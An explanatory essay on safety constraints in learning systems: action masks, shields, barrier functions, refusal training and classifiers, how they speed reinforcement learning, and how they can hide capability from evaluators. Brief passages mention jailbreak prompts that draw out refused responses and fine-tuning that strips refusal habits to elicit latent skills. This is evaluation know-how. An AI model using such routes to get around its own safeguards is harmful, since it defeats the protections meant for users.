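# When safety constraints speed up learning and when they hide capability from evaluators

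## What counts as a constraint, and what does capability mean?

A safety constraint on a learning system is any rule or mechanism that keeps the system from doing some of the things it could otherwise do. For example, a warehouse robot may have a speed limit near people, a chatbot may decline to explain how to make a nerve agent, and a coding assistant may lack permission to delete files. Engineers add constraints to prevent harm. Constraints can also speed up learning, because the system has fewer options to try, and they can mislead evaluators, because a test score reflects what the system did within the constraints, which may be less than it could do without them. Both effects follow from a short piece of mathematics, which uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error.

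### The vocabulary of trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a learner called the agent acts repeatedly in an environment. At each step the agent observes a *state* (its current situation), picks an *action*, and receives a *reward*, a number that is higher for better outcomes. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) give the position of a self-driving vehicle and the health of a patient as examples of states, and a direction of movement and a choice of medication as examples of actions. The agent chooses actions using a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in every state. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, such as a game of chess. The goal of training is a policy with high *value*, the total reward it earns on average, often with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

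The *action space* is the set of actions the agent can choose from at a given moment. In chess, it is the set of legal moves in the current position.

Language models fit the same scheme, though less obviously. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out the correspondence in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the user's prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and an action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The action space is therefore the whole vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3. An episode is one complete response. The reward usually comes only at the end, for instance from a check that the final answer is correct. The policy is the model itself. When such a model uses a search engine or a calculator, it writes the command in tokens, so one can describe its options as tokens or as tools, and a rule against a certain tool is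 in effect a rule against certain strings of tokens.

An agent that starts out ignorant has to try things. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, compares it to someone new to a neighbourhood who has found one route to the supermarket. Following that route every time is safe, but there may be a shorter one that can only be found by taking a detour. Detours take time, and a larger action space offers more of them, most of them useless. *Sample efficiency* is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Theorists use a related, more precise measure called sample complexity, which Chen and colleagues define as the minimum number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold.

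### Where constraints act

A limit can apply at any of four points in a system, and its position largely determines what remains when someone removes the limit.

Some limits act directly on the available actions. An *action mask* sets the probability of listed actions to zero before the system chooses. A *shield* is a component outside the learner that blocks or replaces unsafe actions during training, use or both. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes the simplest form, a function that takes a state and an action and returns 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe, with some default behaviour for states in which every action returns 0. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a version that intervenes after the learner chooses, and only if the chosen action is unsafe. For robots and vehicles, whose actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, engineers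 often use a *control barrier function*, a mathematical condition on the machine's state that keeps the machine inside a safe region as long as the controller enforces it at every step.

Other limits are built into the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, which adds a behaviour on top of what the model already knows. Data filtering instead removes certain texts before training, to try to keep the model from gaining that knowledge at all. Neither method leaves a separate part that an operator could switch off.

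A third place to put a constraint is between the user and the model, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A *safety classifier* is a separate model that screens requests or answers and can stop the main model from responding. Some operators combine it with a *fallback*, which sends blocked requests to another, usually weaker, model.

A model's environment can also limit it, through file permissions, a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), the lack of a network connection, or the computing budget for each task. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) groups several of these under "operational context", along with how the tester accesses the model, the model's settings and its auxiliary tools. Many of these limits have nothing to do with safety. A cap on the number of tokens, for example, generally exists to save money, but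 it can lower a score as much as a safeguard can, which is a reason to count it as a constraint here.

A *guardrail* is any safeguard, acting at any of these points, that limits what a deployed AI system does. A mask that engineers use in training and then discard is a constraint but not a guardrail.

A reward penalty resembles a constraint but falls outside the definition. If a designer subtracts reward whenever a robot bumps into something, the robot can still bump into things, and the penalty only changes which behaviour scores best. This is a different mathematical problem from removing the action, and the inequality below does not cover it.

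### Capability, propensity and what users receive

A system can be capable of a task and still score badly on a test of it. Harding and Sharadin (2024) illustrate this in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* with an imaginary expert who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the skill. Cognitive scientists call the skill competence and the behaviour on a given day performance, and failure in performance does not prove a lack of competence. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They keep the word in quotation marks because they do not want to assume that models have intentions.

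For practical purposes, *capability* here means what a system can do under the best conditions an evaluator can arrange. *Elicitation* is the effort to arrange those conditions through prompting, tools, computing budget or further training. Harding and Sharadin also specify that the conditions must not give the system the answer. For example, if a prompt tells a model to answer 57 to every question, its correct answer to 23 + 34 is not evidence that it can add.

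*Propensity* is what a system tends to do when it is free to choose. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws the same line between what a system can do and what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn the difference into a formula. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, a standard model of testing gives the chance of success on a task of difficulty $b$ as

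$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the system's capability and $a$ sets how sharply success depends on it. More capability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling,

$$P \propto \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big),$$

so that success is most likely in a band around the midpoint of $b_l$ and $b_u$, and both too little and too much of the tendency do damage. The tendency to refuse plausibly works like this in real use: a model with too little of it assists a poisoner, and one with too much turns away a chemistry student. On an exam that counts only correct answers, however, refusing has no upside at all, and a cautious model simply looks less able. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues warn that existing propensity tests often run the two together, mixing a model's tendencies with its capability or with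 its refusal mechanisms.

Deployed performance, meaning what users receive, is a third quantity. Suppose a model can correctly answer 80 of 100 biology questions under the best conditions. Its refusal training makes it decline 15 of those 80, which leaves 65. A safety classifier then blocks 20 of the 65 and passes them to a fallback model, which gets 8 right. Users see 53 correct answers, 45 from the main model and 8 from the fallback. The model's capability is 80 and the deployed performance is 53, while a tester who turned off the classifier but left the refusals in place would find 65. Each figure correctly measures something different, and problems arise when a reader mistakes one for another.

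The example also raises the question of what is being tested. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which maps input tokens to scores for the next token. They treat content filters and hidden instructions as background conditions, like the lighting in the room with the vases. They admit that this is largely a convention, and suggest counting a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays fixed across all evaluations. By that rule, a classifier that nobody ever switches off belongs to the system, and its mistakes count as the system's, while a classifier that testers can remove is a condition of the test. Treating the classifier as part of the system is natural for someone deciding whether to buy the product, but it suits someone worried about stolen weights poorly, since a thief would not run the classifier.

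### The best policy inside the limits

Write $\Pi$ for the set of all policies open to a system, $\Pi_C$ for those that respect a constraint $C$, and $V(\pi)$ for the value of policy $\pi$. Every policy in $\Pi_C$ is also in $\Pi$, so

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_C} V(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi).$$

The inequality holds because the best policy within the limits was already a candidate without them. The two sides are equal exactly when at least one of the best overall policies satisfies the constraint. A shield's accuracy therefore matters, because a shield that wrongly flags a safe action may remove one that every best policy needs.

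In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich (2008) describes a method in which a programmer divides a task into subtasks and permits only some actions within each. For example, a simulated taxi on its way to a destination may move north, south, east or west but may not pick up or put down a passenger. These limits build in prior knowledge and shrink the space of policies that the learner has to search, but he notes that they may also exclude the best policy. With six actions and only ten states, there are $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, ways to assign one action to each state. With four actions, there are about one million. The taxi loses nothing by this restriction, since picking up or putting down passengers on the way would not help it reach its destination. If the programmer instead forbade it to drive west, there would also be fewer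 policies to search, but some passengers might become unreachable.

The inequality follows from logic. The smaller set is often easier to search, but not always. *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* (2012) notes a case in which extra constraints made the optimisation harder although they left fewer parameters to optimise. The inequality also compares only the best policies in each set, not the policies that learners actually find. A learner with finite experience may stop well short of the best policy, and in a huge space it may stop so far short that a constrained learner with the same experience finds a better one. The case for constraints as an aid to learning rests entirely on this possibility, which is consistent with the inequality.

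A test score that a system reaches under a constraint is a lower bound on the best score possible without the constraint, because the policy the system used also belongs to the unconstrained set. The score alone doesn't show how far above it the true maximum lies.

A behaviour that is possible without the constraints will not necessarily occur if somebody removes them. A shielded robot's good record is the joint result of the robot and the shield, and the robot alone may drive into a wall. With a fallback, the score is a lower bound for the pair of models but not necessarily for the stronger one, which may occasionally miss a question that the weaker one gets right. Luck and memorised answers can also push a score above the skill that the test was supposed to measure, with or without a constraint. The idea of a subset also fits some constraints better than others. A mask removes policies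 outright, while refusal training makes certain answers improbable. Harding and Sharadin point out that "jailbreak" prompts (wordings that get around a model's training) draw out responses that the same model refuses under more normal conditions.

### Never learned, or learned and blocked

A system can score zero on a test because it never acquired the skill or because something prevents it from using a skill it has. For language models, *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability *latent* if prompting or steering (directly adjusting the model's internal activity) brings it out, and *absent* if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. For anyone assessing risk, the difference is mostly in how hard the skill is to obtain. A well-chosen prompt may unlock a latent skill in an afternoon, while an absent one takes data, computing power and expertise.

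Where a constraint is applied gives a first guess at whether a skill is blocked or absent. A classifier blocks the use of a skill but leaves the skill intact. Refusal training mostly does the same, because it typically comes after pretraining, when the model picks up its knowledge. Data filtering aims to keep the model from learning the skill at all. Limits on a model's actions and environment can either block a skill or prevent the model from learning it, depending on when they were in force. A model trained with web search but tested without it still has the skill and can't use it during the test. If the model never had a search tool in training, giving it one for the test may reveal very little.

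Caution is a skill that an agent trained with a shield may lack. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* observes that if the shield always replaces the agent's unsafe choices, the agent never has to learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

Latent and absent capabilities are harder to tell apart when evaluators use further training to elicit them, as many do. A short round of training might remove a habit of refusing or teach the skill from scratch, and the score afterwards looks the same either way. The content of the training can help distinguish the two. If a model learns only to stop declining requests, from examples with no chemistry in them, and then solves hard chemistry problems, it must already have had the chemistry skill. If the examples were worked chemistry problems, the result is ambiguous, and it becomes more ambiguous as the number of examples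 grows. Helpful-only models, which are versions without refusal training or other safeguards, largely avoid the problem because they have no habit of refusing that needs to be removed.

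## Why does removing actions make learning faster?

Suppose a task needs five correct choices in a row, only one action is correct each time, and the reward comes after the fifth. A learner that picks at random among 20 actions succeeds on average once in $20^5$, or 3.2 million, tries. If a mask removes 16 of the 20 actions and keeps the correct one at every step, the learner succeeds on average once in $4^5$, or 1,024, tries. The search is 3,125 times shorter because the mask cuts the number of options by a factor of five at each of the five steps.

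The mask helps only if it keeps the correct action at all five steps. If it removes that action at even one step, the task becomes impossible, however long the learner practises. The size of the speedup also depends on how rare the reward is. If the learner found out after each choice whether it was right, and could try again, it would need about 100 guesses without the mask (20 per step) and 20 with it (four per step). The mask would then reduce the number of guesses fivefold instead of 3,125-fold. Masks should therefore help a lot in long tasks with rare rewards and much less in short ones.

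### How a mask works

Masks were already common in game-playing systems when *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gave the first detailed analysis of them. Later work mostly starts from that analysis. Games need masks because their action spaces are huge and most actions are invalid at any given moment. Dota 2, a team battle game, has 1,837,080 actions, including purchases that the player can't afford.

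A neural network has a fixed number of outputs, so an engineer cannot simply delete some of them whenever fewer actions are available. The mask works on the numbers that come out of the network instead:

1. The network gives every action $a$ a raw score $l_a$, called a logit.
2. The mask replaces the score of each forbidden action with a very large negative number, such as $-10^8$.
3. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $\pi(a) = e^{l_a} / \sum_j e^{l_j}$. Forbidden actions get practically zero, and the others again add up to one.
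4. The agent samples an action from these probabilities, and training then adjusts the scores according to the reward.

Huang and Ontañón give an example with four actions that all have a score of 1. Without a mask, each has a probability of 0.25. If the third action is invalid, the mask sets its probability to zero and the other three rise to 0.33. If the agent then picks the first action and earns a reward of 1, the policy gradient, the direction in which training moves the scores, is $1 - \pi(a)$ for the chosen action and $-\pi(a)$ for every other. Without the mask it is $(0.75, -0.25, -0.25, -0.25)$. With the mask it is $(0.67, -0.33, 0, -0.33)$. The masked action's gradient is zero, so this experience does not change its score.

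Huang and Ontañón proved that the learning method remains sound when an outside rule changes the probabilities in this way. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the policy gradient theorem applies to the masked policy. Methods that estimate the value of each action, rather than adjusting probabilities, can choose the best action that the mask allows.

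### Masks against penalties

The common alternative to a mask is a reward penalty for each invalid action. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* that penalties lengthen training, because the agent has to make the mistakes to learn from them.

Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) raise a more basic objection to penalties in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*. In the problems they study, whether an action is valid is fixed, so a learner can find out with a single attempt. Rewards are noisy, so the learner has to average over many attempts to estimate them. A penalty combines validity and reward into one number, which makes the learner treat validity as if it were noisy too.

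A mask does require somebody to know the rule in advance, and Reboul and colleagues also calculated what it costs a learner to find the rule by itself. In their worst case, the agent starts in front of many doors, only one of which is valid, and a wrong door ends the episode. They proved that over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, any algorithm must lose on average at least

$$\frac{H}{4}\min\{T,\, d-1\}$$

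in reward, where $d$ is the number of independent features that the rule depends on. With 20 steps per episode, 101 features and at least 100 episodes, that comes to 500 units of reward, when a perfect episode earns at most 20. An engineer who supplies the mask saves the learner this loss, but may pay for it elsewhere. In civil engineering, for example, checking whether a single design change is permissible can take extensive simulation.

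### The experiment of Huang and Ontañón

Huang and Ontañón compared masks and penalties in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent earned 1 point when a worker picked up a resource and 1 more when the worker brought it back to base. Each game lasted at most 200 steps, and training lasted 500,000 steps. An action had eight parts, such as which unit should act, what it should do and in which direction. The agent chose the unit by its position on the map, and usually only two positions held a unit worth selecting. A random choice was therefore right 12.5% of the time on the smallest map (4×4 squares) and 0.35% of the time on the largest (24×24).

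The mask covered only two of the eight parts, the acting unit and the target of an attack, so agents could still give pointless orders. The comparison agents had no mask and received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. The scores are averages over four runs.

| Map | Random chance of a valid unit | Score with mask | Share of training needed to solve the task with mask | Best score with any penalty setting | Score after removing the mask |
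|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 12.5% | 40 | 8.7% | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 2% | 40 | 11.1% | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 0.8% | 40 | 11.5% | 1 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 0.35% | 40 | 18.4% | 0.5 | 17.4 |

The chance of randomly selecting a valid unit was 36 times lower on the largest map than on the smallest, but masked agents needed only about twice as much training time. Penalties worked on the smallest map if they were the right size. Agents solved the task in 14% of the training time with a penalty of 0.01 and in 51% with a penalty of 0.1, but earned nothing with a penalty of 1. No penalty setting worked on the larger maps. On the 10×10 map, all the agents with a penalty above zero had stopped selecting invalid units by the end of training, but they harvested almost nothing.

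Part of the benefit came from giving the blocked actions a gradient of zero. Huang and Ontañón also tested a "naive" mask, which blocked the same actions but computed the gradient from the unmasked probabilities. On the largest map, agents with the naive mask needed 49% of the training time, compared with 18% for the proper mask, and their policies changed much more abruptly between updates. But the naive mask was not worse on the smallest map, where it scored almost 60 because the agents learned to cross the map and harvest resources on the other side.

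The last column of the table gives the scores of agents that trained with the mask and then played without it. They still harvested, but wasted many moves, selecting an invalid unit about 165 times per game on the 16×16 map. Huang and Ontañón say that these agents did significantly better than those trained with penalties. This is true on the three larger maps, but on the smallest, the agent trained with a penalty of 0.01 scored 40 and the agent whose mask was removed scored 33.5.

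This is a small study of one simple task, and its gap between success and near-total failure is not typical. *No Prior Mask* (Zhong, Yang and Zhao, 2024) cites a result from Honor of Kings, a far more complex commercial game, in which a mask cut training time from 80 hours to 65. That saving of about a fifth is useful, but much smaller than one might expect from the opening arithmetic.

### How learning without a mask buries useful actions

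Slow search does not fully explain why the penalised agents failed. On the 16×16 map, they found their first reward after about 2,200 steps, less than 0.5% of training, but still finished with a score of 1 or less. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann et al., 2026) identifies another mechanism that may have contributed. An agent that learns to avoid an action where it is invalid also becomes less likely to take that action where it is valid, including in places it has never visited.

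The paper's example is a corridor that leads to a staircase. The action "descend" works only on the staircase, so training lowers its score in the corridor. A neural network computes the scores for all squares from the same weights, and the staircase has much in common with the corridor, so the score for "descend" drops on the staircase too. This wouldn't happen if the agent stored separate scores for each square. By the time the agent reaches the staircase, it has almost stopped trying to descend, which is the action it needs there.

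To make this precise, Zabounidis and colleagues write the score of action $a$ in state $s$ as $\phi(s)^\top w_a$, where $\phi(s)$ is the list of features that the network extracts from the state and $w_a$ holds the weights for that action. They make two assumptions. In every state the agent has visited, $a$ is invalid and worse than some valid action. And the features of the unvisited state $s^*$ overlap with those of the visited states. Each training step then lowers the score of $a$ in $s^*$ by

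$$\kappa = \eta\,\phi(s^*)^\top\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(s)\,\phi(s)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the average is over visited states, and $c(s)$ is the probability of $a$ multiplied by how much worse it is than the agent's average action. If these reductions add up to $K_T$ after $T$ steps, and all $n$ actions started out equally likely, then

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}.$$

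The bound holds because any decrease in one action's score is matched by an equal total increase in the other scores, so the softmax denominator never falls below its starting value. The action's probability falls exponentially as its score drops. With 43 actions, lowering the score by a total of about 5.4 is enough to take the probability from 1 in 43 to 1 in 10,000.

Zabounidis and colleagues measured a drop of about this size in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, of which typically five to eight are valid at any moment. "Descend" is valid only when the player is on a ladder and has killed eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, the probability of choosing it in states where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames of a billion-frame run, and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, the probability stayed between about 0.5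 and 1. An invalid action in Craftax does nothing and carries no penalty, so the suppression doesn't depend on one. In MiniHack, a dungeon game with 11 actions, the probability of opening a door fell in the same way, from 0.09 to below 0.001.

Without a mask, a learner can do far worse than random guessing on an action that is essential but rarely valid. If its probability of choosing to go down is 1 in 10,000, an agent standing on the ladder would need 10,000 tries on average, while an untrained agent would need 43. The opening example didn't show this because it assumed that a learner without a mask guesses evenly among its 20 actions.

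A standard way to keep agents exploring is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over many actions. Zabounidis and colleagues proved that this bonus keeps the suppressed probability from falling below $\exp(-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma)))$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, $\beta$ the weight of the bonus and $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards. In practice this lower bound is too small to help much. One of their networks used $\beta = 0.002$ and $\gamma = 0.999$, so with a maximum reward of 1 the exponent is minus 500,000. A larger bonus would raise the bound, but the agent would also spend more time on useless actions.

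In these experiments, masks improved speed more than final skill. With one type of network, agents needed 84% of the training frames to reach a return of 1.0 without a mask and 63% with a mask. With another type, the figures were 29% and 16%. By the end of training in Craftax, the first type scored 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with a mask, while in a simpler version of the game the unmasked agents were slightly ahead, at 19.2 against 18.9. The unmasked agents eventually reached enough ladders to relearn what they had unlearned. The proof treats the network's features as fixed, although real networks change them during training. The features of states where an action was valid and those where it was invalid remained correlated, mostly at 0.4 to 0.8, which is evidence that the proof still applies.

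### Which actions are worth removing?

A mask changes from moment to moment, but designers can also remove an action permanently. In *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020) noticed that top entrants in video-game AI competitions routinely did this, mostly by intuition. The paper's experiments on whether it helped gave very different results from game to game.

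The clearest gains came in StarCraft II, a strategy game with hundreds of basic commands. In a mini-game about producing soldiers, masking unavailable commands was crucial for learning anything, and keeping only the necessary commands raised the final score further. Both changes also helped in a mini-game about building an economy. Neither helped in two others, which involved collecting objects and fighting a small battle. This fits the arithmetic of trial and error, since production and economy require a sequence of different commands before the agent gets any reward.

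In the platform game Obstacle Tower, removing "move backward" was the only removal that made a difference. Agents that kept the action learned more slowly, probably because a step back often cancels a step forward during random exploration. In six Atari games, agents with all 18 joystick actions did about as well overall as agents with only the few that each game uses. In the racing game Enduro, agents with the full set did better, and Kanervisto and colleagues could not find out why.

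In the harder scenarios of the shooter Doom, removing actions lowered agents' scores. The smallest set let agents move forward, turn left and, where there were enemies, attack. Larger sets added actions such as turning right and stepping sideways. These aren't strictly necessary, since an agent can face right by turning left for long enough, but they make good play easier. Kanervisto and colleagues advise designers to start with only the necessary actions and add others back once the agent learns.

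Duplicates are the safest actions to remove. Zhong and colleagues built a four-room maze in which the action "right" appeared up to 32 times, and a standard learning algorithm slowed down or collapsed as the copies multiplied. Their method finds such duplicates without human help. It first explores without any reward and estimates how differently two actions affect the next state, using a measure called KL divergence. It then keeps one action from each group whose members differ by less than a threshold $\epsilon$. They proved that this lowers the value of a policy by at most

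$$\frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\epsilon}.$$

For exact duplicates, $\epsilon$ can be zero, and the loss is then zero too. For near-duplicates, the bound is of little use. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the low end of the recommended range, it allows a loss of 28 times the maximum reward, although no policy can earn more than 10 times that reward. The support for merging near-duplicates therefore comes from the experiments, in which the method learned faster than its rivals. The method also needs experience to learn the mask, though the same mask then worked for several tasks in the same maze.

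### Masks for steering wheels and motors

Continuous actions, such as a steering angle or a motor's thrust, can't be removed one by one from a list. Kanervisto and colleagues found that continuous controls were hard to learn and prevented learning in all but the simplest Doom scenario. They recommend replacing them with a few fixed settings, but these may not allow the precise control that a real machine needs. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) instead developed three ways to mask actions within a continuous range.

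The ray mask scales the full range of actions down to fit the allowed range. For example, if steering runs from −1 to 1 but only 0 to 0.5 is currently allowed, the centre of the allowed range is 0.25. The mask converts a choice of 1 to 0.5, and it converts 0.625, which is halfway between the centre and 1, to 0.375, which is halfway between the centre and 0.5. The generator mask lets the agent choose a point in a simple cube and maps the cube onto the allowed region. The distributional mask is closest to the discrete version because it sets the probability of actions outside the allowed region to zero and samples from the rest.

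Stolz and colleagues tested the masks on four simulated tasks: steering around an obstacle, stabilising a quadrotor drone in two dimensions, doing the same in three dimensions, and making a two-legged figure walk. They also tested a simple shield that replaces each forbidden action with a random allowed one. Each score is an average over ten training runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Share of actions allowed | No mask | Random replacement | Best mask |
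|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | 18.6 |
| Drone, 2D | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Drone, 3D | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 |
| Walker | 8% | 1.2 | 235 | 1,942 |

Agents trained with masks did better than unmasked agents on every task and learned from less experience. On the drone tasks, random replacement did about as well as the masks, so most of the gain there came from keeping the agent inside the allowed set, whatever the method. Masking took more computing time, however, because the program has to work out the allowed set at every step. A run on the obstacle task took under 3 minutes without a mask and between 42 and 97 minutes with one. On the walker task, the distributional mask was about 170 times slower than no mask, and Stolz and colleagues left that mask out of the comparison.

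### Useless actions and unsafe ones

Most of the masks in these studies remove actions that could not have helped, such as selecting an empty square, descending where there are no stairs or pressing a second copy of the same button. Removing them shortens the learner's search without changing the best policy. Stolz and colleagues list other masks that keep only safe actions, for example in lane changing and power grids. Because these came earlier, Stappert and colleagues overstated the case when they wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, masks had so far served only to exclude invalid actions. They built their own masks from human rules of thumb for factory scheduling, managing electricity peaks and ordering stock. These masks often improved the results considerably, but sometimes worsened them when the rule was too strict.

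A safety rule conflicts with the task when it forbids actions that would improve performance. For example, a warehouse robot could deliver more parcels by ignoring its speed limit near people. Even the safety masks of Stolz and colleagues mostly avoid this conflict. In the obstacle task, a collision loses 100 points, so the mask removes actions that a learner would have to avoid anyway to score well.

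The walker is the exception. Its rule capped the combined power of the joints, as a battery might, and any violation ended the episode. More than 92% of possible actions broke the rule, so the unmasked agent kept restarting and learned nothing useful. Stolz and colleagues then dropped the rule and trained an unmasked agent again. It learned slightly more slowly than the agent with the ray mask but finished with a higher average score, 2,178 against 1,942, though individual runs varied by far more than that difference. Only 0.05% of its actions would have been legal under the rule. The mask's huge advantage on this task was therefore only over an agent whose episodes kept ending early.

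## Do safety limits speed up learning in simulators and on robots?

Accidents reduce a learner's experience as well as its reward. Suppose an untrained robot has a 5% chance of crashing at each step, and a crash ends the episode. Its chance of getting through a 100-step task is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, so it hardly ever practises the later steps. If a safety limit cuts the risk to 0.1% per step, that chance rises to about 90%. The mask on the simulated walker helped in much the same way, by keeping episodes from ending early. A safety limit can therefore speed up learning even if it blocks few actions, as long as those actions cause most of the accidents.

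A crash on a real robot can also break hardware, and someone has to reset the robot and its surroundings before training can continue. Engineers may want a safety limit for that reason, even if it doesn't speed up learning. But many robotics studies restrict actions only to make training easier, so their results are weaker evidence about safety limits.

### How to build a shield

A shield has to identify dangerous actions before the agent tries them. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe software that does this for environments with a limited number of states:

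1. An engineer supplies a model of the environment, which lists the states and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety.
2. The engineer writes a safety rule, such as "never enter the lava".
3. The software calculates the risk of every action in every state. This is the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the agent takes the action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards.
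4. The engineer chooses a threshold $\delta$, and the shield allows an action only if its risk is at most $\delta$.

If $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $m(s')$ is the lowest probability of breaking the rule that any policy can achieve from $s'$, then

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, m(s').$$

For example, suppose an agent is on ice near a lava pit. Each move has a 10% chance of sliding the agent one tile towards the lava instead of moving it as intended, and one successful move can take it off the ice. On the tile next to the lava, the safest choice is to leave the ice, with a 0.1 risk of falling into the lava. One tile further away, leaving the ice has a risk of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, because the agent would have to slip twice. Moving along the ice from there has a risk of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, because the agent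 is still on the ice even if the move succeeds. With a threshold of 0.01, the shield allows the agent to leave the ice but blocks the move along it. With a threshold of 0.05, it allows both.

With a threshold of 0.001, both moves are too risky. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then allows only the least risky action, which is to leave the ice. The shield can't guarantee safety in such a state, so it has to keep the agent from reaching it. If other characters are present, the software can calculate risk as if they always make the most dangerous move, so the guarantee holds whatever they do.

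During training, a shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of allowed actions, which works as a mask. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, such as braking. Post-shields work with any learning algorithm, but they can bias learning because the reward after a replacement results from the safe action rather than the one the agent chose.

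The software calculates the risks once, before training begins. Writing the model is usually harder, because it takes expertise and the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. The method also currently works only for small environments, because the software lists every state individually.

### Shields in two grid worlds

Pranger and Könighofer tested pre-shields in two simple grid games, with five training runs for each setting. In the first, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping at each step. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into the lava. Agents trained with a shield threshold of 0.01 or 0.001 earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. Agents without a shield eventually reached a reasonable reward too, but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

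In the second game, an opponent patrolled the grid. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 if the opponent caught it, and lost 0.01 per step. With a shield threshold of zero, which allows no risk if a safe action exists, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. Without a shield, its reward stayed low, and the number of times it was caught rose steadily until training ended.

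The safety limits in both games led to faster learning and fewer accidents, though the shield clearly made the difference between success and failure only in the second game. But the shielded agents also had more information. The software generated its safety model directly from the game, so the shield encoded exactly where the dangers were, while the other agents had to discover them by trial and error. Falling into the lava or getting caught also reduced an agent's reward, so the shield mostly blocked actions that a good player would avoid anyway. The experiments are therefore good evidence that accurate safety knowledge helps a learner, but weak evidence about how rules that conflict with the task affect learning.

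### How a barrier function stops a cart

A list of states is no use for a robot arm, whose joints can take infinitely many positions. Engineers can use a control barrier function there instead. It starts from a function $h$ of the machine's state that is positive or zero when the machine is safe and negative when it is not. In the version for discrete time steps that Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, set out, the controller must keep to

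$$h(\text{next state}) \ge \rho\, h(\text{current state}),$$

where $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. There must also be an action that satisfies this condition in every safe state.

Suppose a cart on a straight track must not hit a wall. If $h$ is the distance to the wall and $\rho$ is 0.9, the cart may use up at most 10% of the remaining distance in each step. At 4 metres from the wall it can move 40 centimetres closer, and at 1 metre only 10 centimetres. Starting from 4 metres, it is still at least $0.9^k \times 4$ metres away after $k$ steps, so it never reaches the wall.

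A safety filter enforces the condition by changing the controller's command as little as possible. When the cart is 4 metres away, the filter shortens a 1-metre step to 40 centimetres but leaves a 20-centimetre step unchanged. For a machine with many joints, the filter finds the smallest sufficient change by solving an optimisation problem at every step.

So far, the cart can stop instantly. A real cart that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If it is only 1 metre from the wall, no filter can save it. The function therefore has to include the braking distance, for example

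$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed towards it and $b$ the braking power. This $h$ is negative for the doomed cart, and the filter would have slowed it down earlier. Finding a suitable function is much harder for a machine with many moving parts.

### Learning with barriers

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) was an early test of barriers in learning. When a safety filter only corrects a policy's actions, such as by steering around an obstacle the policy would have hit, the next round of training may still start from the uncorrected policy. The researchers therefore trained a second network to predict the filter's past corrections and added its output to the policy's actions. Training then continued from roughly what the machine had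 done, and the filter had less and less to correct.

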